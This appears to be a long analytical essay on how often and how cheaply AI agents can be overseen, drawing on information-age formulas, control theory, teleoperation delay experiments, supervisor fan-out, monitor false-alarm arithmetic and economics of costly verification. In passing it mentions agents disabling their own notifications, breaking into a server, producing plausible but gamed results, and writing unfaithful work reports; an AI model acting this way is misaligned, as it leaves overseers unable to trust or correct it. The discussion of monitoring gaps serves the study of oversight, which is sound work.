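Mars is on average about 225 million kilometres from Earth, so a signal takes about 12.5 minutes to travel between them. With one contact a day, the overseer's information is on average about 12 hours 12 minutes old. The table compares this with a trading post that sends letters by a yearly ship and a software agent whose trace somebody reads once a week.

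| Case | Link delay | Review interval | Average age | Saved by halving the link delay | Saved by halving the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mars, daily contact | 12.5 minutes | 1 day | 12 hours 12 minutes | 6 minutes | 6 hours |
| Yearly ship, three-month passage | 3 months | 1 year | 9 months | 1.5 months | 3 months |
| Software agent, weekly review | negligible | 1 week | 3.5 days | nothing | 1.75 days |

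Even for the sailing ship, a second voyage each year would have helped more than a ship twice as fast. Halving the interval between reports saves more time than halving the link delay whenever the interval is more than twice the delay. The probe at Proxima Centauri is an exception, because its daily reports would be 4.2 years old on average and hourly reports would be hardly any fresher.

Irregular reviews raise the average age of the overseer's information. If the link delay is constant, the formula of Yates and colleagues replaces $T/2$ with the average of $Y^2$ divided by twice the average of $Y$, where $Y$ is the length of the gap between reviews. An overseer who alternates between gaps of 1 day and 13 days reviews as often as one who reads every Monday, but the average age is 6.1 days instead of 3.5, and most of the agent's work falls in the 13-day gaps.

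Asking for more frequent reports can also leave a reviewer with older information, because each report takes time to read. Suppose an agent writes a report every 20 minutes and a reviewer takes 30 minutes to read each one, in order. After eight hours, the newest report the reviewer has finished is three hours old. If the agent wrote a report every 30 minutes instead, the newest finished report would be half an hour old. Yates and colleagues describe the same effect in communication networks, where sending updates as fast as possible creates a backlog.

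The reviewer could instead always read the newest report first. This would keep their picture of the agent current, but a break-in recorded in a skipped report would still need repairing. The age of information measures how current an overseer's knowledge is, so it doesn't show whether they have found every past problem.

### The half-life of a report

A day-old report on a glacier is as good as new, while a day-old report on a share price may be worthless. Ornee and Sun (2019), in *Sampling for Remote Estimation through Queues*, analyse a quantity that random disturbances push up and down while it drifts back towards a long-run mean. They give interest rates and the movements of robot swarms as examples. If the last report gave the value $X$, the mean is $\mu$ and the age of the report is $\Delta$, the best estimate of the present value is

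$$\mu + (X - \mu)\,e^{-\theta\Delta}$$

Here $\theta$ measures how strongly the quantity drifts back. The factor $e^{-\theta\Delta}$ is also the correlation between the reported value and the present value. It halves each time the report ages by $\ln 2/\theta$, the report's half-life.

For example, a customer-service agent might usually have about 100 unanswered complaints, with a half-life of two days, and its overseer might receive a report that it has 180. The table shows how the overseer's best estimate changes as this report ages. The last column gives the estimate's average squared error as a share of what it would be if the overseer had no report and guessed 100.

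| Age of the report | Best estimate of the present number | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| New | 180 | 0% |
| 1 day | 157 | 50% |
| 2 days | 140 | 75% |
| 4 days | 120 | 94% |
| 7 days | 107 | 99% |

After one half-life, the squared error is three quarters of its maximum. After a week, the report is practically useless to the overseer.

Half-lives also let us compare slow and fast agents. Suppose, purely for illustration, that reports on any agent have a half-life of 1,000 actions. If a trader at a remote post takes one important action a day, the nine-month-old news in London is about 270 actions old, and its correlation with the present is still 0.83. If a software agent acts every ten seconds and its overseer reviews it weekly, the overseer's information is on average 3.5 days old, or about 30,000 actions. That is 30 half-lives, so the correlation is less than one in a billion.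 The pessimists are right that a weekly review of such an agent reveals almost nothing about what it is doing now. But the overseer could read the trace about every hour and a half and be as well informed as the directors in London, who could not have received reports that often at any price.

Ornee and Sun also work out when to send reports. If the sender can see the current value, the best policy is to report it once it has moved a certain distance from the overseer's estimate, rather than on a fixed timetable. In the complaints example, a program next to the agent could send nothing while the backlog shrank as expected and send a message if it started to grow again. The overseer would get fewer reports and make smaller errors, but would depend on that program to detect the change, as the controllers of Deep Space 1 depended on the software that chose its tones.

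All this assumes that the quantity drifts back towards a mean, but many things an overseer cares about don't. If an agent deletes a file, a report of the deletion is still true a year later. Other mistakes get worse until somebody intervenes.

### Errors that grow between reports

An agent might write a wrong figure in a shared file, and other agents might copy it into their own work. Control theorists call a system unstable if its errors grow when left uncorrected. Most of their exact results concern linear systems, in which an error is multiplied by the same factor at each step, whatever its size. Yates and colleagues note that as information ages, the estimation error levels off in a stable linear system but grows exponentially in an unstable one.

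The overseer then needs a minimum flow of information to keep control. *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) considers an error that grows by a factor $a$ at each step while random disturbances add to it. At each step, a controller receives one message from a fixed list and subtracts a correction of any size.

If $a$ is 1.5, one bit per step is enough to keep the error bounded. Suppose no disturbance is larger than 1, and the controller knows the error is between −4 and 4. Each message contains only the error's sign. If the error is positive, growth will put it between 0 and 6 at the next step, so the controller subtracts 3, which leaves it between −3 and 3. The next disturbance widens the range to between −4 and 4 again, so the range stays the same from step to step. If the error doubled at each step instead, growth would put it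 between 0 and 8, and subtracting 4 would leave it between −4 and 4. The disturbance would then widen the range to between −5 and 5, and the range would keep widening at every step.

When several errors $i$ grow at once by factors $a_i$, the required rate $R$, in bits per step, is

$$R > \sum_{a_i > 1} \log_2 a_i$$

Several groups have proved versions of this data-rate theorem, and *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) reviews them. Controlling an error that doubles at each step takes more than one bit per step, which means at least three different messages if the list of messages is fixed. Controlling two errors that grow by factors of 1.5 and 3 takes about 2.2 bits per step together, or at least five messages. Errors that shrink by themselves require no bits.

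Kostina and colleagues also show that a constant delay doesn't raise this minimum. But the delay can make the error much larger. If each message in the first example arrived ten steps late, one bit per step would still stop the error from growing forever, but the error could reach about 344 instead of 4.

These amounts of data are tiny compared with the hundreds of bits in one line of a log, so channel size is unlikely to stop an overseer from controlling an AI agent. Recognising errors is a more serious obstacle. The sender in the theorem knows how big the error is and which message to send about it, but someone reading a log may see millions of bits and recognise none of them as the sign of an error. Delay is also a bigger problem than the theorem suggests, because an error counts as under control in the theorem as long as it stays finite, even if it is too big for anybody to repair.

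Reports may also get lost. Mo and Sinopoli (2010), in *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, calculate how many have to arrive. Their overseer estimates the state of a linear system with Gaussian (bell-curve) disturbances from noisy reports, each of which arrives with probability $p$ independently of the others. If the largest growth factor is $a$, the average squared error stays bounded only if

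$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{a^2}$$

Each missing report multiplies the squared error by about $a^2$, so a run of $k$ missing reports, which has probability $(1-p)^k$, multiplies it by about $a^{2k}$. If $(1-p)a^2$ is 1 or more, the growth during long runs outweighs their rarity. Keeping it below 1 requires about 31% of reports to arrive when the growth factor $a$ is 1.2, and more than 75% when $a$ is 2.

The formula applies only when one report is enough to tell apart any errors that grow at the same rate. Suppose one error doubles at each step, another doubles and changes sign, and the reports give only their sum. The overseer then needs at least two reports to separate them, so the arrival rate has to exceed 94% instead of 75%.

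The assumption that losses are independent is doubtful for AI agents. If the roughly 10% of Codex traffic that OpenAI's monitors may have missed had been scattered at random, the formula would allow errors to grow by a factor of up to about 3.2 at each step. But a faulty setting can leave one kind of session unreviewed for weeks, and an agent can disable its own notifications. If the missing 10% includes every report on one agent, a 90% arrival rate is much less reassuring.

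### People controlling machines under delay

The ideal controller in these theorems never gets tired or impatient. In the early 1960s, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began testing how people cope with delay. In *Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay*, Sheridan and Ferrell (1963) had volunteers pick up a small block with a simple remote-controlled device under delays of up to 3.2 seconds. *Remote manipulation with transmission delay* (Ferrell, 1965) describes further experiments, in which most operators adopted a "move-and-wait" strategy without being told to. They made a movement, stopped until the picture caught up, and then made the next one.

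This strategy is slow but predictable. Each wait adds roughly the delay plus the operator's reaction time, so Ferrell could use trials with no delay to predict accurately how long a task would take with a delay.

Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, tested whether this held for a more capable arm. He delayed the video picture by 3.5 seconds by running one tape through two recorders. Three people stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and placed a plate over a peg, each at two levels of precision. They could do every task by moving and waiting, and the time they took again rose in proportion to the number of waits. Delay consistently increased the share of time they spent on final positioning, which needed the most precision. With only three subjects, the study is better evidence that the strategy works than of how much time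 it takes.

At Mars's average distance, each wait for a reply from Earth would last at least 25 minutes, so a job with 100 waits would take nearly 42 hours longer. Rover teams therefore send the commands for a whole drive at once.

Delays of a fraction of a second matter when steering a moving car, because it can't stop after every turn of the wheel. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked ten people to steer a simulated robot along a route with a joystick, at delays from 0 to 500 milliseconds. Both speed and accuracy first fell significantly between 200 and 300 milliseconds. Recordings of brain activity showed signs of extra effort at shorter delays, between 100 and 200 milliseconds. The researchers suggest that people reach a limit at about 400 milliseconds, because they found no significant difference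 between 400 and 500, but a study of ten people could easily have missed a difference.

Software can lose control just as abruptly. In *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency*, Khalil and Kwon (2026) replaced the remote driver with a program that steered a simulated car at 30 kilometres an hour using only its camera picture. Over 180 runs, they varied the delay in the picture and in the steering commands. The car completed every route when the picture was 150 milliseconds late, but fewer than half when it was 225 milliseconds late. The program was steering from a position the car had already left, so the car began to swing from side to side. Delaying the commands as well made it fail sooner. The program did not try to predict the car's current position, so these figures apply to simple controllers and may not hold for better ones.

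Waymo's delays of 150 to 250 milliseconds are in a similar range, but its assistants give advice and don't steer. When a car is driven remotely, the link may not cause the longest delay. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025) describes a trial in which the car sometimes took up to 750 milliseconds to respond to the steering wheel, largely because of its own steering system. The researchers considered it safe only below 20 kilometres an hour, a speed at which it would travel about four metres in that time.

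Variation in the delay also matters. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) reports that earlier studies found remote control more tolerant of small, stable delays than of highly variable ones. A driver can learn to turn early to make up for a fixed delay, but not for one that keeps changing. Engineers can also show the operator an estimate of the car's present position instead of its delayed position, as Musicant, Kuperman and Barachman (2025) did with 29 drivers in a simulator in *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving*. This relies on a model of how the car moves, and there is no equally good model of what a language-model agent will do next.

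People most often respond to delay by slowing the machine down. Drivers do this so readily that *Visuomotor adaptation and savings to constant and varying visual feedback delays* had to control the simulated car's speed automatically to study anything else. Slowing down reduces how much happens before the operator's picture arrives, though the delay stays the same. An overseer could do the same with a software agent by making it pause for review before certain steps and letting it run at full speed otherwise.

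### When delay improves incentives

Fresher information always helps an overseer who wants to correct a mistake, but it can harm one who relies on penalties to prevent mistakes. The economists Dilip Abreu, Paul Milgrom and David Pearce showed this harm in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (1991), using a model in which partners work together repeatedly but see only unreliable signs of each other's effort. If the partners are patient enough, they can cooperate better when these signs are released in batches than when each one is released immediately.

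Suppose a delegate gains £1 by neglecting his work for a month. A month goes badly 10% of the time if he is diligent and 30% of the time if he is careless. If the overseer reviews every month, a fine of £5 for a bad month is just enough to deter him, because carelessness raises his average monthly fine from 50p to £1.50, which cancels his gain. But even if he is always diligent, he pays an average of 50p a month in fines for bad luck.

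Now suppose the overseer reviews every two months and fines the delegate only if both months went badly. The chance of a fine is 1% if he is diligent and 3% if he neglects one month. The fine has to rise to £50 to deter him, but bad luck now costs a diligent delegate an average of only 25p a month. Punishing only a run of bad results therefore deters neglect while fining fewer diligent delegates.

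This works only if the delegate doesn't learn how the first month went until the second is over. Otherwise, after a good first month he could neglect the second without risk. He also has to be able to pay a fine ten times as large. The result therefore supports the slow accounting of the trading companies more than it supports infrequent review of AI agents, which may not care about penalties. The delay also leaves any damage from the first month unrepaired for longer.

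### Which actions leave time for correction

A correction comes in time only if the report's wait, two link delays $d$ and the overseer's decision time $h$ add up to less than $H$, the time before the mistake becomes irreversible. With regular reviews at intervals of $T$, a mistake is equally likely to happen at any point between two reviews, so its wait is equally likely to be anything from zero to $T$. The share of mistakes that the overseer can correct in time is therefore

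$$\frac{H - 2d - h}{T}$$

or 0% if this is negative and 100% if it is more than 1. The table applies the formula to a software agent with negligible link delay and an overseer who needs an hour to understand a mistake and act. The times allowed for correction are invented but plausible.

| Mistake | Time left for correction | Weekly review | Daily review | Review every 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
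| Deletes a file that a backup keeps for 30 days | 30 days | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Places an order that the supplier lets customers cancel | 1 day | 14% | 96% | 100% |
| Schedules a payment for two hours later | 2 hours | 0.6% | 4% | 100% |
| Publishes a password that strangers find | 10 minutes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Deletes the only copy of a file | none | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A weekly review is soon enough for the first mistake but nearly useless for the others. Reviewing every 30 minutes leaves time to correct the mistakes with the order and the payment, but not the one with the password, because the hour the overseer spends thinking is already too long. An automated monitor that could withdraw the agent's access within seconds might stop it from publishing a second password. Only a check before the agent acts can prevent the mistake in the last row.

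An overseer can lengthen the time left to correct an agent's action by keeping backups, holding payments for a day or queuing outgoing messages. A backup is enough to move the last mistake in the table to the first row, and keeping one is often easier than finding people to read traces every half hour. These measures don't help once information such as a password has left the overseer's systems, because the overseer can't take it back from whoever has seen it.

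The experiments on delay used mechanical arms, robots and cars, so they can't show how many of an AI agent's actions fall in each row. A company could find out by repeating its agents' recorded mistakes in a copy of its systems and trying to undo them after a minute, an hour, a day and a week. To measure whether errors grow, it could plant a wrong figure early in a session, let copies of the agent continue for different numbers of steps, and count the files and messages that would need correcting. If the count levelled off, delaying a review further would do little extra harm, but if it kept doubling, the company could work out from the growth how soon somebody had to step in.

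A company can also measure how quickly a report goes out of date. Reviewers could read traces that stop an hour, a day or a week before the present and try to describe what the agent is doing now. The company could then randomly assign different review intervals to copies of the same task and compare the damage that remains after correction. These trials are much cheaper with software than with people, but a copy of a company's systems doesn't include its suppliers, customers or competitors. For example, a test inside a sandbox would have missed the later submissions that cited the results OpenAI's model posted to GitHub.

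## What watching costs

Delegating to an agent is worthwhile only if its work is worth more than the cost of monitoring it plus the cost of any harm that monitoring fails to prevent. Pessimists expect these costs to cancel out the gain as the number of agents grows, while optimists expect automated monitors to make the cost of monitoring negligible.

### How many agents one person can supervise

Robotics researchers use the word fan-out for the number of machines one person can supervise. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two times. The neglect time $NT$ is how long a person can leave a machine alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. The interaction time $IT$ is how long the person then needs to put it right. One person can supervise

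$$\frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

machines. If an agent works well for 27 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of help, the answer is ten. Each agent takes up 3 minutes in every 30, so ten agents fill the person's half hour exactly.

The formula assumes that no two agents need help at once, and that the person notices every problem immediately, switches between agents without losing time and never takes a break. The table drops the first assumption. Its times are drawn at random from exponential distributions with the same averages of 27 and 3 minutes, and the person helps agents in the order they ask.

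| Agents | Share of time the person is busy | Average wait before help begins |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 1.6 minutes |
| 7 | 64% | 2.9 minutes |
| 10 | 83% | 6.1 minutes |
| 15 | 98% | 15.9 minutes |

When one person oversees ten agents, the average wait for help is twice as long as the help takes. If two people shared twenty agents, the average wait would fall to 4.2 minutes, because one could answer while the other was busy. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Staying below that level would limit one person to seven of these agents.

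A single problem may affect many agents at once. Suppose one person oversees ten agents and takes three minutes to help each one. If a supplier changes its website and all ten stop at once, the last one waits 27 minutes. If they instead all start making a mistake that becomes irreversible after ten minutes, the person can correct only three of them in time.

Cummings and Mitchell tested the assumption that people notice problems immediately. Twelve people each supervised four simulated military drones through two half-hour missions, one with 7 changes of plan and one with 13. The drones flew themselves, and the person adjusted their routes and schedules. When a drone needed help, it waited an average of 35 seconds if the person was busy with another drone and 264 seconds if the person hadn't noticed the problem. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting in the easier mission and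 72% in the harder one.

To allow for this, Cummings and Mitchell add the waiting time to $IT$ in the formula. In the example above, an extra six minutes of waiting would reduce the number of agents from ten to four. With the waits they measured, the predicted number of drones fell by between 36% and 67%, depending on which software helped the person. It fell least with software that armed and fired the weapons itself unless the person objected within 30 seconds. Another version highlighted busy periods ahead and suggested how to avoid them. People using it became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they neglected drones that needed help. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. The revised formula also errs on the low side, because it counts the time a problem goes unnoticed as if it took up the person's time.

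An AI agent's neglect time is harder to measure than a robot's, because an agent that has misread its goal may keep producing plausible work, while a robot that has stopped in front of a tree plainly needs help. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates the time a robot can manage alone from the time a person thinks it can, and finds that earlier formulas overestimate fan-out. Suppose each agent goes wrong after an hour, but the overseer believes it is safe for four. At three minutes per intervention, the overseer would take on 81 agents instead of 21, and each would spend about three-quarters of its time doing bad work.

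A high fan-out doesn't always mean more work gets done. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time. Running the agents in the first example at half speed would raise the number per person from 10 to 19 without changing the total work they do. Waymo, by comparison, has about 43 cars for each assistant on duty. If all the cars are in service, the formula implies that an average car can drive at least 42 times as long as an assistant takes to help it.

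### Reading a sample

An overseer who can't read every action an agent takes can read a random sample, but small samples usually miss rare faults. With a 1% sample, the agent has to take about 300 harmful actions before the overseer has a 95% chance of catching any. At a minute per action, reading 1% of a million actions takes 167 hours. If all 10,000 turn out to be harmless, the overseer can be fairly confident only that the million include no more than about 300 harmful ones.

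The odds of sampling a bad action change if bad actions come in clusters. If 300 bad actions all belong to three sessions, reading 1% of sessions gives only a 3% chance of including any of them. Sampling individual actions at the same rate would almost certainly include one, but the reviewer might not recognise it, because recognising a fault often requires seeing the whole session, as with the agent that bought a server in parts.

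Srikumar and Nguyen recommend watching an agent more closely in uses where it could do more harm. They note that computer-security teams already combine this approach with sampling, for example by recording one in every 1,000 packets of network traffic. Suppose 10,000 of the million actions are payments or deletions, and that eight of the ten harmful actions are among them. Reading all 10,000 would catch those eight, if the reviewer recognised them as harmful. A random sample of the same size would have less than a one in ten chance of including any of the ten. But the overseer has to know in advance which kinds of action are dangerous, and the other two harmful actions would go unread.

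### The cost of false alarms

An automated monitor can read every action. Suppose it reads a million, ten of them harmful, and flags 90% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones. It would catch nine of the ten harmful actions but also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only one alert in 1,100 would be real. At five minutes per alert, people would need about 830 hours to review them all, or on average more than 90 hours for each real case.

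An agent that acts every ten seconds takes a million actions in under 17 weeks. With a 1% false-alarm rate, reading its alerts would take about 50 hours a week, more than one full-time reviewer could manage. The false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. Over those million actions, raising detection from 90% to 99% would catch about one more harmful action, while cutting false alarms from 1% to 0.1% would save 750 hours of review.

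A second monitor can check the alerts before a person does. The table assumes that this monitor passes on 90% of the real ones and a varying number of false ones.

| Arrangement | Harmful actions caught | False alarms people read | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 9 | 10,000 | 834 |
| Second monitor passes on 1% of false alarms | 8.1 | 100 | 9 |
| Second monitor passes on 20% of false alarms | 8.1 | 2,000 | 167 |
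| More sensitive first monitor (99% detection, 5% false alarms), second passes on 1% | 8.9 | 500 | 42 |

The second row is probably too optimistic. The first monitor has already removed the easy cases, and a similar model may well flag the same harmless actions that the first one wrongly flagged. The second monitor also can't catch anything the first one missed. Making the first one more sensitive reduces these misses, which may be why OpenAI accepts so many false alarms from its activation probes.

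A false-alarm rate also means little without its unit. If the million actions belong to 5,000 sessions and the monitor judges each session as a whole, a 1% rate produces only about 50 false alarms. Even if each flagged session takes half an hour to read, reviewing them all takes about 25 hours. Companies that publish a rate should state whether it is per action, per session or per day.

### Computing power and reviewers

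Software that checks every action also uses computing power, although the two-stage safety filters that Srikumar and Nguyen describe cut Anthropic's extra computation from 23% to about 1%. If the more intensive second check used as much computation per output as the earlier filter, it can have run on at most about 4% of outputs, since 4% of 23% is nearly 1%. The saving therefore depends on the lighter first check passing most harmless outputs. It may be smaller for agents whose ordinary work, such as testing a system's security, resembles misconduct.

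A monitor that follows an agent's whole session has to read more than those filters do. If a session has 200 steps and the monitor rereads everything after each one, it reads 20,100 steps, about 100 times as many as the agent took. If it rereads the session only after every 20 steps, the total falls to 1,100, but the agent can do more before an alert. Storing the monitor's earlier work can also save much of this rereading. Google DeepMind published a plan in June 2026 for monitoring its internal agents, and according to Srikumar and Nguyen, Google expects containing and overseeing agents to become increasingly costly.

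Logs cost money too. Srikumar and Nguyen give the example of a bank whose agents check new customers' identities and credit histories. They argue that storing and processing every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be impractically expensive, and advise recording only what is useful. This would save money, but the bank couldn't later search unrecorded steps for a fault, and would lose one of software's main advantages.

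Human reviewers are likely to remain the more serious limit. At five minutes per alert, a reviewer can handle 96 in an eight-hour day, so 2,000 alerts a day would need about 21 reviewers. The 71% burnout rate in computer security suggests that alert reviewers could burn out too, although security work is stressful for other reasons as well. Five minutes may also be too little. Srikumar and Nguyen point out that when an alert concerns a bank's decision about a customer, the reviewer needs to know banking to tell a defensible judgement from a discriminatory one. If each alert took half an hour, about as long as it takes to read the 7,230-word log from the Magentic-One test, the single monitor's alerts would take 5,000 hours instead of 834.

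### Checking as a deterrent

With human delegates, an overseer can often check much less, because people act differently when they might be checked. In 1979 the economist Robert Townsend analysed costly verification, in which only the delegate knows how a venture turned out unless someone pays to find out. Suppose the venture returns £40, £80, £120 or £160 with equal probability, and an inspection costs £10. The investor could demand £80 and inspect only when the delegate claims to have less, then take whatever there is, up to £80. A delegate who has £120 gains nothing by claiming to have £40, because the inspection would reveal the lie.

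On average, the investor receives £70 and spends £2.50 on inspections, instead of the £10 that inspecting every time would cost. The payment has to be fixed because if it varied with an unchecked report, the delegate would always give whichever report cost him least. Ordinary debt works this way, since a lender has little reason to investigate a borrower who repays on time.

An overseer could similarly give an agent a fixed budget for each task and investigate only when the agent asks for more. This limits spending, because the overseer can see without an inspection whether the agent kept to its budget. But a budget doesn't ensure good work. The agent that used one fruit fly to represent a whole group produced an acceptable number, so its overseer would have had no reason to investigate.

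Checking at random can be cheaper still. If misconduct gains the delegate $g$, a check happens with probability $p$ and always finds misconduct, and the penalty is $F$, then cheating doesn't pay as long as

$$pF > g$$

If a delegate gains £20 by skipping a task and would lose £500 if caught, the overseer can deter skipping by checking just over 4% of tasks. If a check detects a skipped task only half the time, the overseer has to check just over 8%.

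The overseer also has to keep checking when there seems to be no reason to. Suppose each check costs £5 and finding a skipped task saves £100. Checks pay for themselves only if the delegate skips more than 5% of tasks. If the threat of being checked stops him from skipping any, the overseer is tempted to save money by ending the checks, and once the delegate realises this, he can safely start skipping again. The overseer can avoid this by committing to a rate of checks in advance, for example with a program that selects tasks at random.

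If an AI agent doesn't care about penalties, $F$ is effectively zero, so checks are worthwhile only if they correct enough faults. The condition can still apply to the company that runs the agent. If a company saves £1 million by neglecting its monitoring, a £20 million fine would deter it only if the chance of being fined were above 5%. But Gardhouse and colleagues argue that governments currently struggle to provide the technical expertise and costly institutions that inspections require.

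### When watching people became cheaper

Researchers can use new airline routes to measure what happens when watching gets easier. Until 1986, a manager flying from Boston to a factory in Memphis had to change planes in Atlanta. Then Northwest Airlines opened a hub in Memphis and began direct flights. Giroud (2013), in *Proximity and Investment*, used changes like this to study American manufacturing from 1977 to 2005. New routes shortened the trip from headquarters to 10,533 plants by an average of an hour and 43 minutes each way. Giroud compared changes at these plants with changes over the same years at plants whose trip had not become shorter.

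Investment rose by 8% to 9% at the better-connected plants. Their productivity, meaning output relative to what a plant should produce from its labour, materials and equipment, rose by 1.3% to 1.4%. This was worth between $67,000 and $93,000 in profit per plant, in 1997 dollars. Giroud allowed for trends in each plant's area and firm, because a local boom could have attracted both airlines and investment. The effects appeared only after the air route opened. They also held for routes created by airline mergers and new hubs, which a single factory is unlikely to have caused.

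This is strong evidence that easier visits changed what happened at the plants, but weaker evidence that closer watching improved anyone's conduct, because visitors can advise as well as inspect and headquarters largely decides investment itself. The effect on investment was twice as large in firms with few headquarters staff per plant, which suggests that managers' attention was scarce. The effect fell from about 13% before 1986 to 5% after 1995, perhaps because email and video calls had replaced some visits.

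Brazilian firms reacted differently. Chauvin, Chauvin and Chaves (2025), in *Connectivity and Misallocation in Multi-Unit Firms*, compared branches that gained a direct flight to headquarters with other branches in the same city that didn't. A direct flight reduced a branch's chance of surviving the next year, normally 95%, by 12.6 percentage points, and surviving branches employed 7.5% fewer production workers. The researchers suggest that firms closed nearby branches whose customers they could now serve from headquarters, and discovered that managers of distant branches had hired too many people. Overseers who can see more may therefore delegate less. The paper also cites American research in which jobs increased at newly connected plants but fell at the same firms' other plants, so some of the gain may have come at the other plants' expense.

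American trucking gives more direct evidence about conduct. A driver may prefer to drive fast, which wears out the truck, and take a longer break. Companies used to have no way of telling. They could avoid the problem by hiring drivers who owned their trucks and paid for the wear, but owners could refuse a return load the company had arranged. On-board computers began to offer an alternative in the late 1980s. A simple trip recorder cost about $500 and stored the truck's speed and acceleration for the company to read when the driver got back. More elaborate systems cost $3,000 to $4,000 and could also transmit the truck's position during the trip.

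Baker and Hubbard's *Contractibility and Asset Ownership* compares government surveys of 19,308 trucks in 1987, when almost none had on-board computers, and 35,204 in 1992. The share of trucks with owner-drivers fell from 14.6% to 10.1%. In 1992, about 96% of trucks with a computer had a company driver, compared with about 85% of otherwise similar trucks without one. Companies could have produced that gap by putting computers in trucks they already owned, so Baker and Hubbard also followed narrow segments of the industry, such as long-distance food deliveries in refrigerated trucks from California. Driver ownership declined with the adoption of computers, particularly on long hauls, where drivers have the most opportunity to speed and make up time.

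Trucks with computers also used less fuel for the distance they covered, and the difference was greater for company drivers than for owners, who already had a reason to drive carefully. Companies chose which trucks to equip, so this is weaker evidence of causation than Giroud's. But it is consistent with drivers behaving better when the company could check, even though a trip recorder's data reached the company only after the journey. It also suggests that cheap records can replace some of the incentives that employers of distant delegates have relied on.

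### Which figures would settle the dispute

Whether watching AI agents is affordable depends heavily on how much harm each missed harmful action does. The table assumes that the million actions in the earlier example are worth £100,000 to the overseer, that reviewers cost £30 an hour, and that every harmful action they catch is corrected in time. It also assumes that the second monitor passes on 1% of false alarms. It shows how much of the £100,000 is left after subtracting reviewers' pay and the harm from missed actions, but leaves out the cost of computing.

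| Harm from each missed action | No monitoring | One monitor | Two monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| £5,000 | £50,000 | £70,000 | £90,200 |
| £50,000 | −£400,000 | £25,000 | £4,700 |
| £100,000 | −£900,000 | −£25,000 | −£90,300 |

If a missed action costs £5,000, delegation pays even without monitoring, and the second monitor is well worth adding. At £50,000, the overseer does better to have people read all 10,000 alerts, because the second monitor saves £25,000 but discards nearly one real alert. At £100,000, none of these arrangements is good enough, and the overseer should bar the agent from such actions or require approval before them.

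Anthropic's figures cover only the computing cost, the easiest part to measure. A company could measure the rest by giving copies of an agent the same work under different levels of monitoring and planting a known number of harmful actions in their traces. It would need to record how many alerts people read, how long each took, how many of the planted actions they caught, and what it would have cost to repair the damage from those they missed. The trial should last months, because reviewers who catch nine planted actions out of ten in the first week may catch far fewer after reading thousands of false alarms.

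## Whether records and reports show what agents did

A company with enough reviewers can still misjudge its agents if what the reviewers read is wrong. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) observe that developers rarely follow each action, so the agent's own report often becomes their main account of what it did. Other overseers read a summary of that report written by a colleague or another agent. Optimists about monitoring usually have in mind overseers who read the full trace.

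### What a summary can't restore

Suppose an agent got a figure in one of four equally likely ways: from a published table, from a stored copy of that table, through a login its user supplied, or by breaking into a server. Telling these apart takes two bits of information. A summary that includes only whether the source was public contains one bit. Someone writing a second summary from the first alone cannot recover the other bit. If they guess that the agent used a login, their summary will look more detailed but will be no better as evidence.

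Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. Let $E$ be the event, $S_1$ a summary of it, and $S_2$ a second summary whose writer has seen only $S_1$. The mutual information $I(E;S)$ is the average number of bits by which reading $S$ reduces the reader's uncertainty about $E$. Then

$$I(E;S_2) \leq I(E;S_1)$$

A summary of a summary can't contain more information about an event than the first summary did, and it often contains less. Suppose an agent is equally likely to have broken a rule or not, and each writer misreports their source on this point one time in ten. The first summary is right 90% of the time and contains 0.53 bits of information about whether the agent broke the rule. The second is right 82% of the time and contains 0.32 bits.

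*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) applies the inequality to messages between AI agents. An agent that has all the information can do at least as well as an agent it would have sent a message to, because it can write the same message itself and then decide as the recipient would have. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) objects that this argument assumes an agent makes perfect use of a long text. People don't make perfect use of long texts either, and someone who skims a half-hour log may learn less than someone who reads a good half-page summary of it.

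*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) separates information lost in messages from information the recipient got but failed to use, partly by running trials in which the recipient gets all the information. An overseer who misses a fault could do the same by giving the full trace to a reviewer who had seen only the summary. If the reviewer then finds the fault, the summary left out too much; if not, a longer summary probably wouldn't have helped.

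### Control loss

In 1967 the economist Oliver Williamson modelled a similar loss in large firms. In his model, managers pass instructions down through layers of staff, and each layer carries out only a share $\alpha$ of what the layer above intended. After $n$ layers, a share $\alpha^n$ of the original intention remains.

| Kept at each layer | After 3 layers | After 5 layers | After 10 layers |
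|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |

Williamson called this control loss and used it to explain why firms don't grow without limit. An extra layer lets a firm employ many more people, but a smaller share of each person's work is useful to the firm. If workers are paid half of what fully useful work is worth, and each layer preserves 90% of the usefulness, workers seven layers down cost more than they contribute.

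The same arithmetic applies to reports passed up to the overseer, but the layers probably don't all lose an equal share. If the first layer leaves out failed attempts, the overseer never hears of them, however accurately the other layers pass on the rest. The overseer may still receive a nearly complete account of the successes. Instructions are easier to preserve in software than in a firm because the program that starts each sub-agent can attach the overseer's original wording.

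### Sub-agents and compressed histories

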